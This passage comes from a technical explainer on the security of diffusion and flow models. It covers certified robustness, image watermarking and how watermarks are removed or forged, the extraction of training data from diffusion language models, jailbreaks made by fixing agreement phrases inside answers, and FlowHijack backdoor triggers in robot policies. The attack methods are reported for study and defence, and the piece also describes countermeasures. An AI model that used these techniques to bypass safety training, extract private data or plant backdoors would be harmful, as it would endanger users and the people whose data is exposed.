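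R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. With two labels, suppose all we know is that a classifier returns the right one for a share p of the noisy copies of x. Among all such classifiers, the one that does worst on copies of x + δ separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the image by δ lowers its share to

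Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

The ratio ‖δ‖/σ also determines the divergence D. Dividing a noised diffusion sample by the coefficient a gives the original image plus noise with σ = s/a, so D = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). In the opening example, σ is 0.75 and ‖δ‖ is 0.5. A label that wins more than 75% of the noisy copies is therefore safe from any change of that length. The defender estimates this share, p, from thousands of copies, so the certificate typically has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

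Cohen and colleagues had to train a classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead placed a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. They chose the noising step where s/a = σ, computed the denoised estimate once and classified it. This single estimate gave better accuracy than full sampling, even though the latter produces sharper images. This is probably because the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy copy, and further random steps can only lose some of it or add invented details that mislead the classifier.

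The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images that are classified correctly and certified for at least the given radius. The last two columns come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), which trained one network to both denoise and classify.

| Radius | Classifier trained on noise (2019) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) | Same method, smaller classifier (2025) | Single combined network (2025) |
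|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 41.4% | 51.2% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 21.2% | 32.6% |

The drop of 8 to 13 points with a smaller classifier suggests that much of the 2022 improvement came from using a stronger classifier. The combined network is also faster, certifying an image in 1 minute 41 seconds using 100,000 noisy copies, while the diffusion method took nearly four minutes for 10,000.

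Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported a higher result in *DiffSmooth*, 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, but Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they reran the method with a different classifier and fewer noisy copies.

These radii are small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8/255 in about 1,000 values. The DiffPure test on ImageNet allowed a change of 4/255 in every value, which can add up to a length of about 6.1 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5 therefore can't be compared with DiffPure's 41%.

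Certification has the same trade-off as purification, since a larger radius needs more noise. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the models that did best at a radius of 0.5 classified 82.8% of unaltered images correctly, while those that did best at 2.0 classified only 60.0% correctly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image. The proof still holds if the choice is the same everywhere within the certified radius, so the method also uses smoothing to certify the choice. On ImageNet, this gave a relative improvement of 17.1% at a radius of 1.0.

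### Protective changes to artists' images

Artists can make small changes to their pictures so that they are harder to imitate. Glaze, from the same research group as the data-poisoning tool Nightshade, alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style, while the picture looks almost the same to people. Its makers argue that anyone can teach a model an artist's style from a few pictures without asking, and that a tool that makes this harder is worth having even if it doesn't work forever. Related tools protect photographs of faces.

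*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested whether protective changes to an image survive processing after publication, and found that diffusion-based purification neutralises them. In a related test with adversarial examples on ImageNet, one purifier raised robust accuracy from 0% to 65.6%, close to the 69.0% achieved with the same purifier on unaltered images. The attack targeted only the classifier, not the purifier.

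In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026), several general-purpose purifiers left visible traces of the protection on photographs of faces. A purifier designed for protected images removed changes aimed at both the autoencoder and the denoising network. It also did better than the general-purpose purifiers on protections designed to withstand purification. These tests used faces, so they are less direct evidence about paintings, where an imitator may care about brushwork that purification would also smooth away.

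The divergence formula suggests that noise alone does not defeat the protection. Changing every value of a 512 × 512 picture by 1% of the brightness range adds a pattern of length about 17.7 on the model's scale. At a = 0.8 and s = 0.6, D is 280, so anyone who knows the pattern can still detect it easily. As with DiffPure, removal depends on what the denoiser treats as noise. A protection could in principle exploit this, as the stronger attacks on DiffPure did.

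The artist, however, is in a worse position than someone attacking a classifier, who can study the purifier before choosing the change. The artist has to choose the change without knowing which purifier an imitator will use. The imitator can also try several purifiers, or several random draws of one, and keep the best result. A stronger change would help, but viewers would begin to notice it. The artist also can't update copies that other people have already downloaded, so the protection has to withstand purifiers that don't exist yet.

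## Can a generated image be traced to the model that made it?

A provider can usually recognise its own images if it marked them and nobody has tampered with the mark. The mark can be signed metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the picture. For unmarked images, investigators have only detectors that look for statistical traces of generation, and these can't dependably identify which model made a picture.

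### Signed metadata and detectors

Signed metadata is a record in the image file of where the image came from. The provider computes a short digest of the content and signs it with a private key, so anyone can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. A record copied to a different picture fails this check because the digest no longer matches. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, links the EU's metadata rules to a common format for such records, the C2PA manifest.

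The record is easy to lose because it is stored separately from the pixels. A screenshot does not include it, so a picture without a signature may still have come from a generator.

A detector needs no cooperation from the provider. It is typically a neural network trained on examples to tell generated pictures from photographs, or one generator's pictures from another's. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, stresses the practical case in which an investigator has only a few images from the suspected model and no access to it. The experts who drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) judged that detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 10,000 of every million genuine photographs as generated.

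### Where a watermark enters

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) introduced a watermark in the starting noise. Stable Signature instead fine-tunes the image decoder to put a 48-bit message into every picture it produces (*Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, 2026). Google's SynthID-Image marks the finished picture, and Google has used it on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (*SynthID-Image*, 2025).

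| Where the mark enters | Examples | How the provider reads it | Can someone with the weights leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, pseudorandom codes | Recovers the noise by inversion | Yes, by starting from ordinary noise |
| Image decoder | Stable Signature | A second network reads the pixels | Yes, by replacing or retraining the decoder |
| Finished image | SynthID-Image | A second network reads the pixels | Yes, by skipping the marking step |

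Some newer designs add the watermark at other stages. *CLaW* (2026) adds a signal to the latent representation during sampling and works with the flow models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) trains a hidden code into the velocity field. Its training objective rewards velocities that match the code, so the watermark seems better suited to identifying a stolen model than to tracing a single image.

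### How a mark in the starting noise works

The provider takes four steps:

1. Choose starting noise that contains a secret pattern.
2. Generate the image with a deterministic sampler.
3. Later, estimate the starting noise of a suspect image by inversion, which runs the sampler backwards.
4. Test whether the estimate contains the pattern.

Tree-Ring applies a Fourier transform to one channel of the noise, splitting it into waves of different frequencies. It replaces a disk of low frequencies with a pattern of rings and transforms the result back into noise. The test measures the distance between the recovered pattern and the original. Rings look the same after rotation, which helps the mark survive when someone rotates the picture. However, *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that Tree-Ring can't reliably distinguish many keys, so it is better at identifying a provider than an individual customer.

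Gaussian Shading stores a message of many bits in the noise. In its simplest form, each bit determines whether a number in the noise is positive or negative, and the provider draws the number from that half of the Gaussian distribution. If the bits look random, the noise does too. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so a 256-bit message can appear 64 times. To read the message, the provider recovers the signs and takes a majority vote across the copies of each bit.

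Signs are easier to recover than exact values. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and +1, a long step backwards gave 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the sign was still right.

If a provider uses the same signs for every image, its images share a systematic bias. *Hidden in the Noise* explains that attackers can exploit such a bias by comparing the averages of marked and unmarked images. The PRC watermark avoids a fixed pattern by using a pseudorandom code, a set of sign patterns that look random to anyone without the key. According to *Luminark* (2026), the provider verifies both Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark by inversion.

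### How many matching bits are enough?

An unrelated image should match each bit of a random 256-bit message with a probability of one half. The number of matches then has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. If the provider requires at least 180 matches, the normal approximation gives

P(at least 180 matches) ≈ 1 − Φ((179.5 − 128)/8) = 1 − Φ(6.44) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹

with Φ as in certified smoothing. This is about 6 in 100 billion, and the exact binomial figure is about 3 in 100 billion. The mark can therefore lose 76 of its 256 bits and still provide very strong evidence.

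The chance of a false match grows with the number of keys. A provider that checked ten billion unmarked images against one key would expect 0.6 false matches. With a separate key for each of a million customers, it would expect 600,000, so tracing an image to a customer requires a stricter threshold.

Longer messages also tolerate more errors. For a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a 48-bit message needs 38 matching bits, or 79%, while a 256-bit message needs about 159, or 62%. A 10-bit message can't reach that rate, because even a perfect match occurs by chance once in 1,024 tries.

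The calculation assumes a random key unrelated to the image, so it covers only chance matches. A forged mark can pass the test as easily as a genuine one.

### Why the recovered noise is wrong

Long steps are one source of inversion error. Another is that a provider checking a picture from the web usually doesn't know the prompt. It therefore inverts without guidance, which follows a different path from generation with guidance. According to *ONRW* (2026), the deviations accumulate, grow with the guidance strength and make the recovered noise non-Gaussian. The autoencoder adds further error, since encoding a finished picture does not return exactly the code that produced it.

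Any change to the image after generation also shifts the starting point of the inversion. *FARI* (2026) points out that several samplers designed for accurate inversion assume no such error. Methods that correct the inversion by optimisation are often unstable, and the shifted starting point can make them fail completely.

The test for Gaussian Shading doesn't need the noise to be recovered accurately. *OSI* (2026) found that the message's accuracy rose steadily over 50 inversion steps, but when each bit appeared 64 times, the image encoder recovered more than 98% of the bits without any inversion. If the errors are independent, this requires only about 63% of the individual signs to be right, and about 53% would be enough to reach 180 matches on average.

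### Flow models and few-step samplers

In a flow model, inversion runs the velocity equation from λ = 1 back to 0. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (Umrajkar and Singh, 2025) tested this on FLUX.1-dev and compared it with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows the squared error in the recovered noise, divided by the squared length of the true noise. For two unrelated noise vectors, this ratio would be about 2.

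| Image | Error without the prompt | Error with the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unaltered | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev, unaltered | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| FLUX.1-dev, blurred | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, with added noise | 1.77 | 1.82 |

On unaltered images, inversion was more accurate for FLUX than for Stable Diffusion, and the Tree-Ring test was nearly perfect even without the prompt. After blurring or added noise, inversion recovered very little of the starting noise. Blurring raised the average distance from the ring pattern from 22.8 to 37.5. The limit that gives 1% false positives on clean images is 36.95, so the test would miss the watermark in a typical blurred image.

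Umrajkar and Singh argue that rectified flow itself is the cause because its straight paths discard information needed for inversion. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the two methods are equivalent here and an exact velocity equation is reversible in either case. The two generators also have different architectures and text encoders, which Umrajkar and Singh mention as further causes. A fair test would be to train the same network with both losses.

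Inverting a model trained to generate in one step poses a different problem, because the model has learned to jump from noise to image and may have no velocity at intermediate points to run backwards. A single step back would be enough if the underlying paths were exactly straight, but learned paths usually curve. *FARI* mentions SwiftEdit, a fine-tuned model that inverts in one step, but it relies on one-step generators and has not been shown to work for ordinary multi-step ones.

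Another solution is to skip inversion. *AudioNoisePrints* (2026) relies on generated speech remaining measurably similar to its starting noise, so the provider of a flow-matching speech model can compare the sound's spectrogram directly with the secret noise. Marks in the decoder or the finished image do not depend on the number of steps either.

### Ordinary processing

The broadest recent comparison, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of processing and attack. It used 1,000 images from each of two collections and set the false-positive rate at 0.01%.

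Many modern watermarks survived moderate JPEG compression, blur, changes in brightness and small crops. Rotating the image by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them, because the detector could no longer locate each part of the message. The few designs that include a separate signal for realigning the image held up better. Among watermarks added after generation, StegaStamp was the most robust overall but also altered the image more visibly.

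Longer messages helped only up to a point. ChunkySeal hides 1,024 bits in an image but was no more robust than designs with shorter messages, probably because each bit gets a smaller share of the permitted change to the image.

Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, a variant of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, has state-of-the-art robustness to common image changes. They developed the system themselves, and when they reported this, only trusted testers could use SynthID-Image's verification service.

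### Deliberate removal

Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture, did the most damage in Abud and colleagues' tests. Regenerating with FLUX was among the most destructive attacks on watermarks added to finished images, while DiffPure, a purifier designed to protect classifiers, was relatively weak. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, which both mark the starting noise, survived regeneration much better, but no watermark withstood every attack.

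A theoretical limit helps explain the difference. Suppose a mark changes an image by δ, and a regenerator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ before redrawing it. By the Gaussian comparison behind certified smoothing, every possible test satisfies

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + ‖δ‖/σ)

If ‖δ‖ = σ, no test can recognise more than about 9% of marked images at a 1% false positive rate, even with the secret key. This assumes that the marked image is within a known distance of an unmarked version and that the denoiser receives only the noisy copy. The result doesn't guarantee that the redrawn picture will look like the original, because that depends on the denoiser.

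The guarantee needs an impractical amount of noise for marks in pixels. For the 1% change to a 512 × 512 picture in the previous section, setting σ equal to the change's length of 17.7 would leave a data share of only 5%, so almost nothing of the picture would survive. In practice, much less noise is usually enough because the denoiser also removes the faint pattern, as it does in purification.

The theorem's first assumption does not hold for marks in the starting noise. Different noise produces a different layout rather than a slightly altered picture, so ‖δ‖ is large. Redrawing the image while keeping its layout tends to keep the mark. Removing the mark requires changing the layout or altering the image in a way designed to mislead the inversion.

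Stable Signature also marks images during generation, but its decoder writes the message into the image's fine detail. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found Stable Signature vulnerable to removal, so marking during generation doesn't by itself protect against regeneration.

Adding a second watermark to an image can also overwrite the first. In Abud and colleagues' tests, using the same watermarking method twice usually erased the first message, though with methods that use a secret key, the message could survive if the second key was different. Watermarks added during generation were almost unaffected by later watermarks of other kinds.

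### Forgery

A forger puts a provider's watermark on an image that the provider's model did not make. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks using a single marked image and no access to the provider's weights. They transferred the watermarks to both real photographs and newly generated images.

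The attacks estimate the marked noise using an unrelated model, which can even have a different architecture and latent space. This works because, as noted earlier, the noise recovered from an image depends little on the network. The secret key doesn't prevent forgery, because the forger copies the pattern without reading it.

Watermarks that resist removal tend to be easier to forge, because a pattern that survives when someone redraws a picture can also survive when someone draws a different picture around it. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* reports that Gaussian Shading resists removal but not forgery, while Stable Signature does the reverse.

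One defence against forgery ties the watermark to the meaning of the image, so that a mark copied onto an image of a different subject does not match it. *SemBind* (2026) uses this defence against forgers who can query the service and know the algorithm but not the key. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) studies when forgery succeeds and bases a defence on the distortions that forgery introduces.

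Forgers can also adapt to watermarks based on an image's meaning. *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection* (2026) tested an attack that alters part of an image while keeping it coherent with the rest, which is harder to catch than a mark pasted onto an unrelated subject. Under SEAL, which takes the image's meaning into account, 81% of the altered images still passed as marked, compared with nearly 100% under Gaussian Shading, Tree-Ring and WIND.

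The strongest reported defence steers the meaning of the generated image as part of the watermark. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* reports 99% accuracy under removal attacks and 96.3% under forgery. These figures come from the designers' own tests, and new attacks may do better. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), which also uses a meaning-based watermark, cautions that its experiments don't establish security against an attacker who deliberately targets the encoder or detector.

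### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*).

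The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show national authorities that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Black Forest Labs, Google and OpenAI. The Commission's list does not include Stability AI or Midjourney.

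For images and video, signatories generally have to:

- use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark;
- offer a free tool for checking their marks, open to the public if the public may see the content;
- make the marks robust to ordinary processing, including cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning;
- assess how well the marks resist removal, regeneration and copying onto other content;
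- make their checking tools work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027.

Current technology comes fairly close to meeting the requirement that watermarks survive ordinary processing, although rotation still defeats many of them. It is much further from resisting deliberate attacks. The code requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, and it lets providers use internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A provider could therefore comply with the code while using a watermark that a determined attacker can remove.

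Using both a signature and a watermark covers some of the gaps. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a watermark often survives a screenshot, which removes the signature. But an image with a watermark and no signature could be either a genuine output that lost its metadata or a forgery. Providers could resolve many such cases by keeping compact fingerprints of everything they generate and checking the image against them. The code makes fingerprinting optional because of its cost and the risk to privacy.

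Open models leave a larger gap because anyone who runs the weights can omit most marks, although the code encourages developers to build in watermarks. Hamit notes that the law does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a picture made at home with a downloaded model may carry no mark.

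## Do the same weaknesses appear in text and robot models?

Some of them do. Diffusion language models can reproduce their training data, and flow-matching robot policies can contain backdoors. These language models can also fill in words in any order, which gives attackers new ways to extract training data and get around safety training.

### Masks instead of Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise suits pixel values, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Most recent diffusion language models therefore use masked diffusion, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Noising replaces tokens (words or parts of words) with a mask, a placeholder that shows only that something is missing. Each round of training has four steps:

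1. Take a training text and draw a masking rate m at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask with probability m.
3. Give the result to the network, which returns a probability for every possible token at each masked position.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The masked-prediction loss is

loss = (1/m) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum covers the masked positions and xᵢ is the true token at position i. Dividing by m keeps lightly masked texts from counting for less. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the average of −log p is 1.04 per masked token. The loss is 2 × 1.04/0.2 = 10.4 with two tokens masked at m = 0.2, and 8 × 1.04/0.8 = 10.4 with eight masked at m = 0.8. Like Ho and colleagues' loss for images, this one comes from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data.

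A masked diffusion language model starts with only masks and fills in some of them at each step, often those where it is most confident. An ordinary language model instead adds one token at a time from left to right. The table shows how each might write the same sentence.

| Step | Masked diffusion | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | |
| 1 | The □ □ the □ □ | The |
| 2 | The □ closed the □ door | The nurse |
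| 3 | The nurse closed the heavy door | The nurse closed |

The diffusion model finishes after three steps, while the other model needs three more. But the diffusion model fills in the words within each step independently. If two blanks are equally likely to be "San Diego" or "New York", filling both at once gives a mixture such as "San York" half the time. Filling them one after the other avoids this, because the second word then depends on the first.

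### The leading diffusion language models

The leading commercial model in late 2026 is Mercury 3, which Inception released on 19 October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models built for speed, on a range of benchmarks. Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times their speed.

The main model with public weights is DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by fine-tuning an ordinary language model with 25 billion parameters. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 steps on average and reaches roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one graphics card. It starts from random words instead of masks. At each step it keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the rest with new random words. Other recent models mentioned in the report include LLaDA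 2.1, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, Seed Diffusion and Gemini Diffusion.

DiffusionGemma trades some quality for speed and scores lower than the similarly sized Gemma 4, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. The same article describes iLLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch. Its base version averages 63.9 points on standard tests, against 63.3 for the left-to-right model Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction training, however, iLLaDA trails with 67.1 points to Qwen2.5's 77.1.

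Security research lags behind these releases. The studies below mostly used two older masked models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, so their results may not apply to Mercury 3 or DiffusionGemma.

### More steps, more exact copies

Image generators can reproduce some of their training pictures. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in text. It counts a passage as extractable if the model has at least a given chance of completing it exactly within 10,000 attempts. For a 50% chance, each attempt needs only about a 1 in 14,400 chance of success.

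They prove that taking finer steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy, and usually raises it. If "New York" is the training text in the example above, filling both blanks at once reproduces it with a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, while filling them in turn gives ½ × 1 = ½. The proof assumes that the samplers fill the blanks in the same order and that seeing more of the correct text never makes the rest harder to recover. Real samplers may change the order when the number of steps changes, so the proof may not apply to them. In an experiment on 200 partly masked passages that a 1.1-billion-parameter model could already recover fairly often, the chance of an exact copy was clearly higher with one step per token than with a single step.

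Luo and colleagues then compared this model with a left-to-right model of the same size. They trained both on the same data with the same computing budget, then for one pass through the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on the emails. The attacker sees the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and tries to make the model produce that address or number. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers the attacker had at least a 50% chance of extracting.

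| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters, one step | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| Left to right, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA-8B, one step | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B, one token per step | 179 | 23 |

The diffusion model leaked far fewer addresses than a left-to-right model of the same size. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder to learn long unbroken passages, while left-to-right training closely matches the test. Slower learning could also contribute, because a masked model learns to predict only about half the tokens on each pass through the data, while a left-to-right model learns to predict all of them. After a single pass through the emails, the masked model may not have memorised as much yet.

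To check that they were measuring memorisation, the researchers compared the Enron emails with spam from another collection and found the Enron emails easier to reconstruct. This comparison has the same flaw as some membership tests on image generators, because office emails and spam differ in more ways than whether the model trained on them.

### Filling gaps in redacted text

A masked model can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) argue that tests based only on the preceding text therefore underestimate the risk. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and the left-to-right model LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes.

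In their most realistic scenario, a company or hospital trains a model on private documents. An attacker later obtains copies with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered their release, and asks the model to fill the gaps. The table shows the share of email addresses the attacker recovered exactly.

| Information used | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
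| Text before the address | 16.3% | 2.9% | 35.9% |
| Text before it, then the text after it to rank 16 guesses | 23.4% | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Text on both sides, by filling the gap | 40.5% | 10.8% | Not tested |

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B filled in only 1.4% of the addresses correctly, so nearly all of the 40.5% comes from the private data. This baseline is a better control than the comparison with spam. Gap filling also recovered 28.9% of phone numbers from LLaDA-8B and 35.8% from Dream-7B. The test makes the attacker's task easier by masking exactly as many tokens as the missing item has. A blacked-out line would not reveal the number of tokens, so a real attacker might have to try several lengths.

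In both studies, diffusion models leaked less than comparable left-to-right models when the attacker had only the preceding text. Luo and colleagues ran their main comparison on small models trained from scratch in the same way, with one pass through the emails. Wang and Asokan used larger existing models, trained them on the emails for longer, and gave the attacker the text on both sides of the gap. Since both studies included LLaDA-8B and the Enron emails, the most important difference is probably which text the attacker had. Even with gap filling, neither diffusion model leaked as many addresses as LLaMA-2-7B did under the strongest attack on it.

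Wang and Asokan also found that more steps exposed more addresses, as Luo and colleagues' theorem predicts. But making LLaDA-8B work through the text in small blocks, nearly from left to right, reduced leakage. This qualifies Luo and colleagues' suggestion that left-to-right generation is the upper limit for exact copying. Their theorem compares different numbers of steps within the same generation order, and doesn't establish which order reveals the most.

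The models could also recover a user's prompt from the response. After training on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, LLaDA-8B reproduced 3.4% of the prompts exactly and Dream-7B reproduced 1.8%. Wang and Asokan say attackers can't access this leak in left-to-right models, though an attacker could still use such a model to rank guessed prompts, as LLaMA-2-7B ranked guessed addresses.

Further fine-tuning on general instructions gave little protection against leakage. Afterwards, LLaDA-8B revealed fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers. A service can reduce leakage by generating text in fewer steps, though this somewhat lowers quality.

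### Safety training and the beginning of an answer

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but in left-to-right models this training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Researchers call this weakness shallow alignment. An answer that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but the training has much less influence on the rest of an answer once it has started by agreeing.

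A diffusion model can fill in words anywhere in the answer first, then fit the remaining words around them. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects safety by fixing a short phrase in the answer before generation began. In LLaDA's chat version, placing a phrase typical of agreement at the start raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 93.9%, and placing it three quarters of the way through raised the share to 29.7%. In Dream, the share rose from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1% respectively. The beginning of the answer therefore still matters most, but checking only the beginning is not enough. The experiment requires control over part of the answer, which a service that accepts only prompts may not allow.

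Unsafe answers were often nearly refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, the model predicted refusal words at some point, but the sampler fixed them in place in only 4.1%. The researchers propose a sampling rule that fixes these words early if the model keeps predicting them. The rule made both models safer without retraining and largely preserved their usefulness.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights instead. They show the model harmful answers with random tokens masked and train it to put an end-of-text signal in every gap. Because the masking rate varies, the training covers answers at every stage of completion, whatever order the model fills them in. The table shows the success rates of attacks on LLaDA.

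| Training | Attack that exploits gap filling | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 82.9% | 60.2% |
| Further training on refusals | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Stop signal at every position | 1.3% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training barely affected the gap-filling attack, which supports the view that the defence has to cover the whole answer. The new method left the model's general ability almost unchanged, and the model refused none of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The method was weaker against attacks that disguise the request itself, and one of these succeeded 16.7% of the time.

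### Robots that move by flow matching

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Some of these models generate movements as a series of tokens, while others, such as the open model π₀, use flow matching. In the flow-matching models, the data sample x is a short sequence of movements, which the velocity field produces from random noise. The network also receives the images, the instruction and the robot's current position. For an arm with seven joints and a sequence of 50 time steps, x has only 350 numbers. Flow matching produces smooth movements, while converting movements into tokens can make them less precise.

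An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, put backdoors into π₀. As with image generators, the attacker alters an open model and publishes it for others to use. The triggers were ordinary sights that a user would have little reason to notice, such as an upside-down cup or a potted plant in the background. Depending on the version of the attack, the trigger made the robot move towards a fixed pose or narrowly miss its target. The table shows results for the near-miss version on four sets of simulated tasks.

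| Tasks | Clean model's success | Backdoored model's success, no trigger | Attack success, state of an object | Attack success, background object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied positions | 96.8% | 96.0–96.7% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Varied objects | 98.8% | 96.4–98.8% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| Varied goals | 95.8% | 94.9–97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed tasks | 85.2% | 81.8–82.8% | 64.4% | 88.9% |

Without a trigger, the backdoored models were typically within 3.5 percentage points of the clean one. The largest drop was 6.1 points, for the fixed-pose version on the mixed tasks. Many of the attack rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 trials for each. If so, a true rate of about 93% could still produce a measured 100%.

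The attack also depended on the cup's orientation. With the cup upside down, it worked in at least 95% of trials, even when the researchers moved the cup or changed its size within a realistic range. With the cup upright or on its side, the rate fell to about 10%.

Token-based policies have backdoors too, so flow matching is not the source of the problem. An and colleagues adapted BadVLA, an attack designed for token-based policies, to π₀, and it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when the trigger was a conspicuous white patch. It was much less reliable with less noticeable triggers, with success rates as low as 11.2%.

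### Defences and physical tests

Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them did not stop the attack on π₀. An and colleagues also tried blocking any movement that ended more than 10 centimetres from its correct target. This reduced the success rate of the fixed-pose version from 100% to 17.8%, but the near-miss version's rate fell only to 82.2%. The filter also needs the correct end point of each movement, which may be difficult to provide outside a prepared test. Speed limits would not help much either, because the attack kept the arm's speed close to normal.

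Further training on clean examples weakened the fixed-pose backdoor but didn't remove it. After 10,000 steps, its success rate fell from 100% to 67.7% on one set of tasks and from 73.3% to 55.6% on another. Most of the decline on the first set came in the first 5,000 steps, so training for longer might not lower the rate much further.

A more promising defence looks for the trigger while the robot is working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's internal activity and compares it with normal runs. If the activity looks abnormal, the defence searches for a small part of the camera image whose removal makes the activity normal again, then paints over that part. On a token-based policy, this reduced the BadVLA attack's average success from 100% to 7.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The paper also reports lower attack success on π₀.₅, a successor to π₀.

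Fu and colleagues did not test the defence on FlowHijack. An upside-down cup takes up a small part of the image, so the search might find it. The search would be less suited to a trigger that is part of the object the robot has to handle. In such cases, they intend the system to stop safely and don't promise that it can continue the task.

An and colleagues also tested their attack on a real robot arm, with ten tasks in a desk scene and a kitchen scene. In one task, a white bag in the background made the arm miss an ink bottle that it otherwise picked up. They report that the robot worked well without the triggers and consistently failed with them, but they give no success rates. The tests therefore show that the attack can work outside simulation, but we can't tell from them how reliable it is.
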